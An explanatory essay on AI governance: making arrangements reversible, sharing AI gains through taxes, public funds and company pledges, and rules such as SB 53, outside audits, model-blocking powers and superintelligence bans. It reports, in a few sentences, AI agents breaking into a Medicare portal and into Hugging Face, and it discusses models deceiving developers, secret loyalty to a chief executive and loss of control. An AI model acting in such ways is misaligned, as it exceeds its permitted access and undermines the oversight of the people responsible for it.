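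Müller and his co-authors appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat. But a permanent bad government would also be irreversible, so the principle supports both creating the controls and preventing anyone from having them. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects more generally that the principle focuses on the harm a technology might do and tends to leave out the harm of going without it.

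This conflict gets worse the more the authority has to control. A ban on releasing self-replicating AI would cover one kind of software, and most people might never notice it. To stop Bostrom's joyless workers from taking over, the authority would have to limit how everyone may live and work for as long as competition lasts. Someone could support the ban and still think this broader control would be worse than the takeover it was meant to prevent.

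### Keeping the choice open

Governments could make their first arrangements temporary. Forethought's note on world government proposes that a coalition of democracies develop AGI under an agreement that its members have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. The idea comes from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which countries set up in 1964 under interim rules that gave the United States about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement, signed in 1971, limited any member to 40 per cent.

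Intelsat is a case of a leading country giving up some control on schedule. However, the United States needed other countries to build ground stations and buy satellite services, so those countries had bargaining power. A project that controlled superintelligence might not need anyone else. If its members ignored the expiry date, no outside power might be able to make them comply.

Dividing authority over an AGI project among several governments would reduce the risk of it falling under the control of dictatorships. Suppose five governments share control, any three can take the project over, and each has a one-in-five chance of becoming a dictatorship. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least three become dictatorships is about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if one government is in charge. The real benefit would be smaller, because democracies often get into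 trouble at the same time and for the same reasons.

Forethought would fix each country's voting power in advance, giving larger countries more. Otherwise a country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. But Forethought acknowledges that fixed votes may eventually match the population as badly as seats in the American Senate do. Dividing authority also brings back some of the competition that central control was supposed to end. Coalition members could agree to act together against self-replicating AI and still compete over nearly everything else. But if each also ran its own AI project, none would want to be the slowest.

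More time to think would improve any of these arrangements. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real decision, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but legislatures and voters would still need time to argue.

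The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a much longer pause. Once humanity is safe from catastrophe, it would spend perhaps centuries working out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Hendrycks argues that even people who dream of settling other galaxies should be willing to wait, since each year of delay would put at most a few galaxies out of their reach. That argument leaves out people who are ill now and would die before AI found a cure. Robin Hanson objects that anyone powerful enough to enforce the pause might never agree to end it.

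### Whether the far future can guide law

Many people doubt that anyone can usefully plan for the far future. If a law has a 10 per cent chance of being repealed in any decade, the chance that it's still in force after a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. Its indirect effects could last longer, but nobody could predict them. So a legislator has reason to think about the year 3000 only if some choices last far longer than laws ever have, which is what people who worry about lock-in claim.

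The evidence for such durability is thin, as some of the people who take the idea most seriously admit. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

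A small chance of doing enormous good usually comes with a small chance of doing enormous harm, and legislators may be unable to tell which is larger. A law that delays AGI by five years might prevent democracies from hastily setting up something permanent and bad, but it might also let an autocracy build AGI first. The principle that even a small chance of influencing such large stakes matters more than anything else makes this decision feel more important but no easier, because it multiplies both possibilities by billions of years. People could also use it to excuse almost any sacrifice today, because nobody alive can check what happens in the year 3000.

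This is a good reason to judge most AI laws by their likely effects over the next ten or twenty years. If two laws look equally good on that basis, a legislator can still prefer the one that's easier to undo. Waiting for better evidence is often easy to undo as well, but not when someone else can act first. For example, if a parliament delays deciding who owns the asteroids, someone may already have taken them, and the parliament may have to take them away.

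## Ways to share the gains through taxes, public ownership and company pledges

Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and OpenAI have all proposed giving ordinary Americans a share of the growth AI brings, but they disagree about who should own the AI systems.

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing the gains by how much control over capital they give to citizens. Philanthropy gives none. A universal basic income (regular cash for everyone) gives a little, because citizens can vote for the politicians who tax the companies. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of assets, gives more because the state can also vote as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, each citizen directly owns income-earning assets such as shares.

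| Scheme | Where the money comes from | Who can stop it | If the companies move abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | The owners | The gifts can continue |
| Basic income | Taxes | Any later legislature | The country may lose the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Returns on shares the state holds | A government that spends or sells the fund | The state keeps its shares |
| Basic capital | Returns on shares citizens hold | A government willing to confiscate them | Citizens keep their shares |

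Philanthropy is quicker to start than taxes or public ownership. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). But the donors decide who benefits, and people who get nothing usually can't sue for a share.

A government could introduce a basic income in its next budget and end it in a later one. This is more likely if people lose the leverage their work gives them. Shares are harder to take away, but people can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was very high, and many people sold their vouchers cheaply. The vouchers failed to give most Russians a lasting stake in the country's industry, though rigged auctions later caused much of the harm from privatization.

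A ban on selling would prevent this, though it would also stop someone from using the money for a house or an operation. The United States has begun a small version of basic capital. Under a 2025 law, American children born from 2025 to 2028 can get $1,000 in a stock fund that they generally can't touch until they are 18. If the fund grew by 7 per cent a year after inflation, each child would have about $3,400 at 18, which wouldn't support anyone for long.

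Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a state might hand out shares even though people could buy capital with their basic income. People may save too little or invest badly. A large fund can invest in many private companies that small investors can't get into. Widespread ownership might also protect people who own nothing, as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect the owners' neighbours from an oppressive government.

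Trammell and Ho even consider giving each citizen a switch that could turn off a particular machine, so that people without jobs could still go on strike. They admit this may sound cartoonish, and millions of switches attached to power stations and hospitals would be dangerous. But the example shows how little control an ordinary shareholder has.

### Taxing companies that can move

More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on people's pay. If pay shrinks as a share of the economy, governments will need to tax something else. OpenAI has called for higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and for a tax on automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’ as it sounds alarm*.

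An AI company could avoid a profit tax by selling the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then shifting profits there by paying the subsidiary large fees to use it. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by the tax expert David Gamage that would make this pointless. Governments would treat a company and all its subsidiaries as one business and divide its worldwide profit according to where its customers are. If the company earned $100 billion in profit and made 30 per cent of its sales in Germany, Germany could tax $30 billion of that profit, even if the company moved its headquarters to Singapore.

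A token tax would also be collected where the customer is. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge business customers by the token. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, which would raise money even from companies that make a loss. But a 10 per cent tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise only about $29 per American. The tax would also miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and it would make AI more expensive for hospitals as well as for advertisers.

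The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think a token tax could make sense while people are still the main consumers. If AI systems eventually used most of the economy's resources, for instance to build more AI, sales to people would be too small a part of the economy to tax. Governments might then have to tax computing hardware, even though this would distort investment.

Taxes on capital deter investment. In 2017 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and let companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated that the law raised corporate investment by about 11 per cent. That effect is substantial, but too small to determine whether an AI industry exists.

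How much a tax deters investment also depends on what companies can deduct. Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent and a company spends $100 on a data centre. If it can deduct the whole cost at once, it saves $50 in tax. (If it has no profits to deduct the cost from, the state has to send it the $50.) The state has in effect paid half the cost and later takes half the proceeds, so a project that was worth doing without the tax is still worth doing. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent on roughly this principle, and oil companies still invest there. But they have to go to Norway to extract its oil, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre in another country.

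There may also be very little profit to tax. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that the leading AI labs are cutting prices to compete with each other and have no profits to share. This is a problem for a tax on the labs' profits, but other companies in the industry are making large profits. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, earned more than $100 billion in its last full financial year.

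A government could also tax what a company is worth. Gamage suggests a low annual tax on business wealth alongside the income tax. At a rate of 1 per cent, a company worth $1 trillion would owe $10 billion even if it had never made a profit. The company might have trouble finding the cash, but the government could accept shares as payment instead. Officials would also need to estimate the value of companies that aren't on the stock market.

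### Half the shares in a public fund

In June 2026 US Senator Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would put half the shares of large AI companies into a public fund. Congress has not passed it.

The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes the range of affected companies as "massive". A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, halving existing shareholders' stakes. The bill uses receipts only to decide which companies it covers, although the R Street Institute says the tax falls on gross receipts. A company without profits could pay the tax, because issuing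 shares costs almost nothing.

The Treasury would get half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. For example, if Meta split off an AI company and Mark Zuckerberg's extra-vote shares carried over to it, they would no longer be enough to outvote everyone else.

Each year the fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value. If the companies were worth $10 trillion, the payment to each of 340 million people would be

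$10 trillion × 0.5 × 0.05 / 340 million ≈ $735

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders' office puts the payment at more than $1,000. A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for only about $2 trillion of that. Most of the money would therefore have to come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of companies such as Google. For the fund to pay everyone $20,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth $272 trillion. The payment could help people at today's valuations, but nobody could live on it unless AI became a far larger part of the economy.

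Sanders' office says the bill "would guarantee" that the economic benefits of AI improve everyone's lives, but the bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5 per cent. Congress would still have to pass a law releasing the money, and it could spend it on housing or health care instead of cheques.

Alaska's experience suggests that it matters whether the law protects payments to residents. The state has saved part of its oil income in a fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. Its constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend because the state was short of revenue, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled a year later that he had the power to do so. Alaskans got $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

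The fund could also struggle to find the cash, because the bill says no payment can force it to sell shares. Most of the money would probably have to come from dividends, and large American companies typically pay out a little over 1 per cent of their market value each year. At 1 per cent, the $735 would fall to $147. The fund could use its votes to press for larger dividends, but the companies would then have less money to invest.

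A less prominent clause could harm investment more than the initial tax. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number for free. Suppose the Treasury and private shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 billion. The company sells $10 billion of new shares and builds a data centre that adds $15 billion to its value. The Treasury's half is now worth $57.5 billion, and the new investors need shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves the original private shareholders with $47.5 billion, a loss of $2.5 billion on a project that made $5 billion. They gain only if the data centre is worth more than twice what it cost.

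Amending the bill to make the Treasury pay for its new shares, or to let its stake shrink like everyone else's, could fix this. The original private shareholders would then gain $2.5 billion from the same data centre. Companies could also avoid the problem by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but young AI companies often have no profits to reinvest.

The tax also isn't really a one-time event, because people founding an AI company next year would know that half of it would go to the Treasury once its annual AI revenue passed $200 million. Some would still go ahead, since half of a very valuable company is worth a lot, but others might start it in another country.

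Existing companies would find it harder to leave. A foreign company that bought an American AI company would count as American for tax purposes if the American company's old shareholders owned more than half of the foreign company, or if its managers mostly stayed in the United States and it kept significant business there. The bill makes an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new home country, and a large AI company might be able to use it. But once the fund had a company's shares, it could keep them wherever the company went.

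Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI work. By comparison, AT&T had about two years to break itself up after settling with the US government in 1982. Google uses AI in its search engine, advertising and phones, so it's hard to see how anyone could separate its AI work from the rest, especially in 90 days.

### Whether a state that owns AI companies would regulate them

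A government that owns half of an industry loses money when it regulates that industry strictly. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the annual payment in the earlier example would fall from $735 to about $662, and politicians might hesitate to explain the drop to voters.

Governments already have a stake in profitable companies because they tax them. At the current federal rate, the US Treasury gets $21 of every $100 of a company's taxable profit. If it also owned half the company, it would be entitled to half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50. Owning half would therefore make the government's existing temptation to go easy on the company nearly three times as large.

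The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, also worries about the fund's directors. *An End to AI Competition?* argues that companies could use a government director to get rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning government contracts. Directors with shared goals might also lead rival companies to behave alike. The bill forbids the fund from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but this would be hard to enforce because every director would have the same instructions.

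Sanders' bill tells those directors to put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit when they conflict. That could make the companies safer than they would be under private owners, but it might also reduce dividends, leaving the fund with less income than its supporters hope.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules would constrain the president, but the Supreme Court has weakened similar protections against removal for other officials since 2020. A president who overcame these limits would control half the votes at every large American AI company.

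Norway has managed the conflict between owning and regulating fairly well. In 1991, when the state wholly owned the oil company Statoil, it began taxing carbon emissions from offshore oil production. But it has also kept approving new oil exploration, which critics see as proof that oil revenue influences its decisions.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund avoids part of the problem by investing only abroad, so it doesn't own the companies that Norway's government regulates most closely. An American fund could similarly buy a broad mix of shares from around the world. It would lose little if American regulators were strict with AI companies, but it would have fewer votes at those companies and gain less if they became enormously valuable.

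### What companies have promised

Some proposals for sharing the gains rely on voluntary commitments by companies. Under the Windfall Clause, designed by O'Keefe and colleagues, a company would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with thresholds set as shares of world output. The company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on profits above that.

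World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company that earned $2 trillion would therefore owe about $171 billion, or $21 for each person on Earth. A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign because they would get goodwill immediately and would probably never have to pay. A court could enforce the promise if it were a proper contract. But someone would need the right to sue, and a company might try to escape by moving its most profitable AI into a new business that hadn't signed.

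From 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the company's non-profit parent. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit foundation its 26 per cent stake. The foundation can also get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the old cap or the new 26 per cent stake is better for the public depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose the cap would have let investors take $1 trillion altogether. If the company eventually produced $1 trillion for its owners, the non-profit would have received nothing under the cap and would receive $260 billion from the stake. If the company produced $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the cap and would receive $2.6 trillion from the stake. The extra shares would narrow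 that gap. Still, the new arrangement gives the public more if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much less in the case the cap was designed for, where AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company has ever been.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the purpose of OpenAI's non-profit because they supervise charities. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring, and they obtained commitments that the non-profit would keep control of the company's board. They still allowed OpenAI to remove the cap on investors' returns. A voluntary limit may not last if it makes raising money harder, even when public officials have a say.

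In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent the company's value rose above a set baseline. The fund might give money to non-profits or directly to particular groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Eight days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided.

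At Anthropic's current value, 5 per cent would be about $50 billion. If the fund paid out a twentieth of that each year, it could give every American about $7 a year, or everyone on Earth about 30 cents. The fund's later share depends on how each 50 per cent increase in the company's value is measured. If the company becomes ten times as valuable as the baseline and each increase builds on the last, there are five full steps and the fund could reach 15 per cent. If each increase is instead half the original baseline, there are 18 steps and the fund could reach 41 per cent.

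Outsiders would have little power to enforce any of this. Anthropic would wholly own the fund as a company, which makes it more flexible than a charity, but no charity regulator would supervise it in the usual way. The board would decide whether to add the extra shares. The main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as five people with no financial interest in the company who will eventually choose most of its directors. The trustees could pick directors who take the promise seriously, but a worker who lost her job to Claude couldn't sue them if they didn't.

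### Letting AI agents judge the policies

*Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares many of these policies. It used an automated evaluation with multiple AI agents to assess 24 policies on labour, welfare and taxation, in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that needs almost no human labour. The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy, built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

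A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and reduces the payment by 40 cents for every dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $8,000, and someone who earns $30,000 gets nothing.

This fits a least-regret strategy because the payments adjust to whatever happens. If AI takes few jobs, the scheme costs relatively little. If a programmer loses a well-paid job and can't find another, she becomes eligible without having to prove that AI was to blame. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied several possible futures for the American economy and concluded that policies that work in many of them would be especially valuable.

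A common objection to a guaranteed income is that people would work less. In four American experiments between 1968 and 1982, husbands whose families were offered a negative income tax cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers cut theirs by more. Such reductions would matter much less if machines could do the work.

Paying for it could be harder. If all of the roughly 270 million American adults lost their earnings, the guarantee alone would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about three-fifths of current federal revenue, and much of that revenue would disappear along with the wages. A negative income tax would therefore need money from something like the capital taxes or public funds described above to keep working when people need it most. It also leaves people about as dependent on later governments as a basic income does.

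An AI agent's score for such a policy is weak evidence of how the policy would turn out. Nobody has data from an economy with AGI, so the agents have to extrapolate from what people have written about economies that needed workers. If several agents run on the same model, they probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent economists. Researchers could test the method by having the agents score past policies whose results the agents had never seen.

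The ranking also depends on how much each goal counts, which a country has to decide because it can't be computed. For example, one policy might score 9 for welfare and 3 for feasibility, while another scores 6 and 5. The first has the higher weighted average, 6 to 5.5, if the two goals count equally, but the second wins by about 5.3 to 5 if feasibility counts twice as much as welfare.

A companion essay with the same title, by Jacobs and Imas (2026), discusses eleven policies and considers people's agency separately from their welfare, along with feasibility and durability across scenarios. Considering agency separately makes it easier to notice when a policy would keep people comfortable without giving them more say. Both publications come from a company owned by Alphabet, which would lose a great deal under Sanders' bill. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, though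 it doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

### People in countries without AI companies

Most of these schemes would pay people in countries that already have rich AI companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) instead suggests that one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere. The host country, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them.

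Bostrom's main reason is that existing property law may be more reliable than a hastily invented institution. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a reason to defend everyone's property rights. China might also be less hostile to an American AGI company if Chinese investors owned part of it. In one version, any single country could own perhaps 20 per cent. The company could also put some data centres abroad, so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

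This would spread ownership more widely than an American government project, at least by one measure. Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership across the world is about 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 is the most unequal. If the United States nationalised AGI and all Americans benefited equally, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would have everything and the coefficient would be about 0.96. But 0.90 is still very unequal. The comparison also assumes that an American project would share nothing with foreigners, though the government could choose to share some of the gains.

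Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf. That would be expensive. Malawi has about 0.27 per cent of the world's people, and buying the same fraction of one company worth $1 trillion would cost around $2.7 billion, roughly a quarter of the country's annual output. If the shares paid out 5 per cent annually, each Malawian would get about $6 a year.

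Foreign investors need some assurance that the United States won't take their shares, but the promise against confiscatory taxes would probably rule out Sanders' bill and might prevent American voters from taxing a huge windfall later. Bostrom still expects governments to collect ordinary taxes from the companies and their shareholders. A treaty could protect investors better if it stated a maximum tax rate in advance, since Sanders and a venture capitalist would define "confiscatory" very differently.

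Countries without AI companies can also tax AI sales to their own citizens, using the customer-based taxes that Gamage proposes, but they may need the seller's government to tolerate this. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on the revenue of large digital companies after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Malawi is unlikely to keep such a tax under similar pressure if it acts alone, though a large group of countries with the same tax might.

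Otherwise, people in poor countries would get cheaper services and whatever richer countries chose to give them. Cheap AI doctors and tutors could be worth far more to them than a few dollars in dividends, but someone would still have to pay for the medicine those doctors prescribe. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2024 the main donor countries gave an average of 0.33 per cent.

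## Rules that limit who controls advanced AI, and the case against them

A dividend from AI companies would give people money, but it wouldn't limit how the owners of an AGI, or a president with access to one, could use it. Limiting that requires rules about the AI systems themselves. Legislators have started to write such rules, mostly to prevent accidents and misuse, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon.

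| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Documentation; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage |
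| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Much the same as SB 53 |
| White House commitment | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits | Hacking, biological and chemical threats |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026, not law | Outside evaluations, with a court able to halt a model | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
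| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced in September 2026, not law | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Loss of human control, overthrow of the government |

None of these texts includes measures to limit the concentration of wealth, and only two include measures related to concentrated control. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers systems that could overthrow the US government. The EU AI Act covers serious harm to society in general, and a code of practice that most leading developers have signed includes concentration of power in a long list of examples. But the code requires companies to analyse only four dangers for every one of their most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

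A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still train its AI to put the chief executive's orders first. But rules aimed at accidents can make such a scheme harder to hide, and some kinds do this better than others.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

In California, a large AI developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. It must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to left this out.

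SB 53 generally counts losing control of a model as an incident only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. So the law might not have required OpenAI to report its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal.

A company's staff often know about a problem long before regulators do. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes New York Times reporting that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 forbids companies to punish safety staff who report a breach of the law or a specific danger of catastrophe. An engineer who found that her company's model secretly favoured its chief executive might struggle to show either, because catastrophe means mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage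 in one incident. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a crime, but training a model to be loyal to one person may not be a crime. Protecting staff who report secret loyalties would place almost no burden on honest companies.

### Outside audits

Published safety plans are of limited use if nobody checks them. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page commitment at the White House that includes outside audits. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. President Trump described it as "morally binding".

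The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes the deal's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

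Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audits or can punish anyone. This matters even more for limiting control than for preventing accidents. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, so an auditor who found him misusing the company's AI would report to directors he can replace. The commitment may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception. According to Görgen, the leading labs also plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, and its jobs would include defining how companies report incidents.

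Auditors can go easy on whoever pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For about half the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

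Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That probably isn't enough, since an evaluator who hopes for more work from the same company still has a reason to be lenient. Congress could instead copy the Gujarat experiment by charging AI companies a levy and having a public body assign the evaluators.

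### The power to block a model

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for outside testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the main difference is that the government could stop a release under Anthropic's plan, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not.

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued for the stronger version. He had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that this stage was over. He now wants governments to regulate frontier AI like aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control,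 and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks, but only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

It is unusual for the head of a company to ask for a regulator that could stop him from selling his main product. But the rules would also give Anthropic an advantage over newcomers, because it already tests its models heavily and would find them easier to meet.

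The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress is much narrower than the essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but only a federal judge could halt the model (BagheeraAltered, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, 2026).

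Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thinks the draft might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

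"Imminent" is probably the most damaging word in the draft. A model that can help design a virus does no harm until someone decides to use it that way, and no evaluator can predict when that will happen. A judge could therefore find the danger foreseeable but still have to allow the model's release, because nobody could show that the harm was imminent.

Someone who worries about a president's power over AI may prefer that a judge, rather than an agency, decide whether to block a model. A president can fire the head of an agency or tell him which company to punish, whereas a federal judge serves for life and has to give reasons. Congress could make it easier to block a model and still leave the decision to the courts.

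The comparison with aircraft has a discouraging side too. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Sharing access with courts, legislatures and the opposition

Blocking the release of a dangerous model keeps it from the public, but it may leave the company that built it and the executive branch as its only users. If the danger comes from exclusive access, giving the model to more people can be safer.

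In the early 1970s, Congress depended heavily on the president's budget office for its figures while President Nixon was refusing to spend money that it had approved. In 1974 Congress created its own Congressional Budget Office. A comparable rule for AI could require that whenever the executive gets a more capable model, the legislature's staff, the courts and the main opposition party get it at the same time. If a president used the model to find legal grounds for postponing an election, the opposition's lawyers could use it to look for flaws in the argument.

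Amodei proposes a version of this for ordinary people. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. He also suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and would ban fully autonomous ones inside the United States. He worries that AI can't safely "be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". This part of his essay addresses control of AI far more directly than any of the six texts in the table.

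Sharing the model wouldn't be enough. An agency with a thousand times as many chips as the opposition could run a thousand times as many copies, so a serious rule would have to provide computing power too. SB 53 takes a small step in that direction by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, though the state would still have to pay for it.

Each extra user might leak or misuse the model. Giving a court access is less risky than that suggests, because a court needs help with law and evidence, and developers could give it a version that won't help anyone write malware or design a virus.

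### Bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the most capable AI systems. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. That definition covers AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers some of today's models.

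The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. He considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January, but President Trump could still veto it.

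*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control. A ban that worked would prevent anyone from getting rich or powerful by owning superintelligence. But the bill would also create a department to monitor every frontier system in the country, and its head would serve in the president's cabinet. This would move a lot of power to the executive, the branch best placed to misuse it.

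*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a more detailed case for stopping. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, so the companies and countries racing to build it would lose control to it. If he's wrong, AGI would make its owner extremely powerful, which would give everyone else a different reason to want it stopped.

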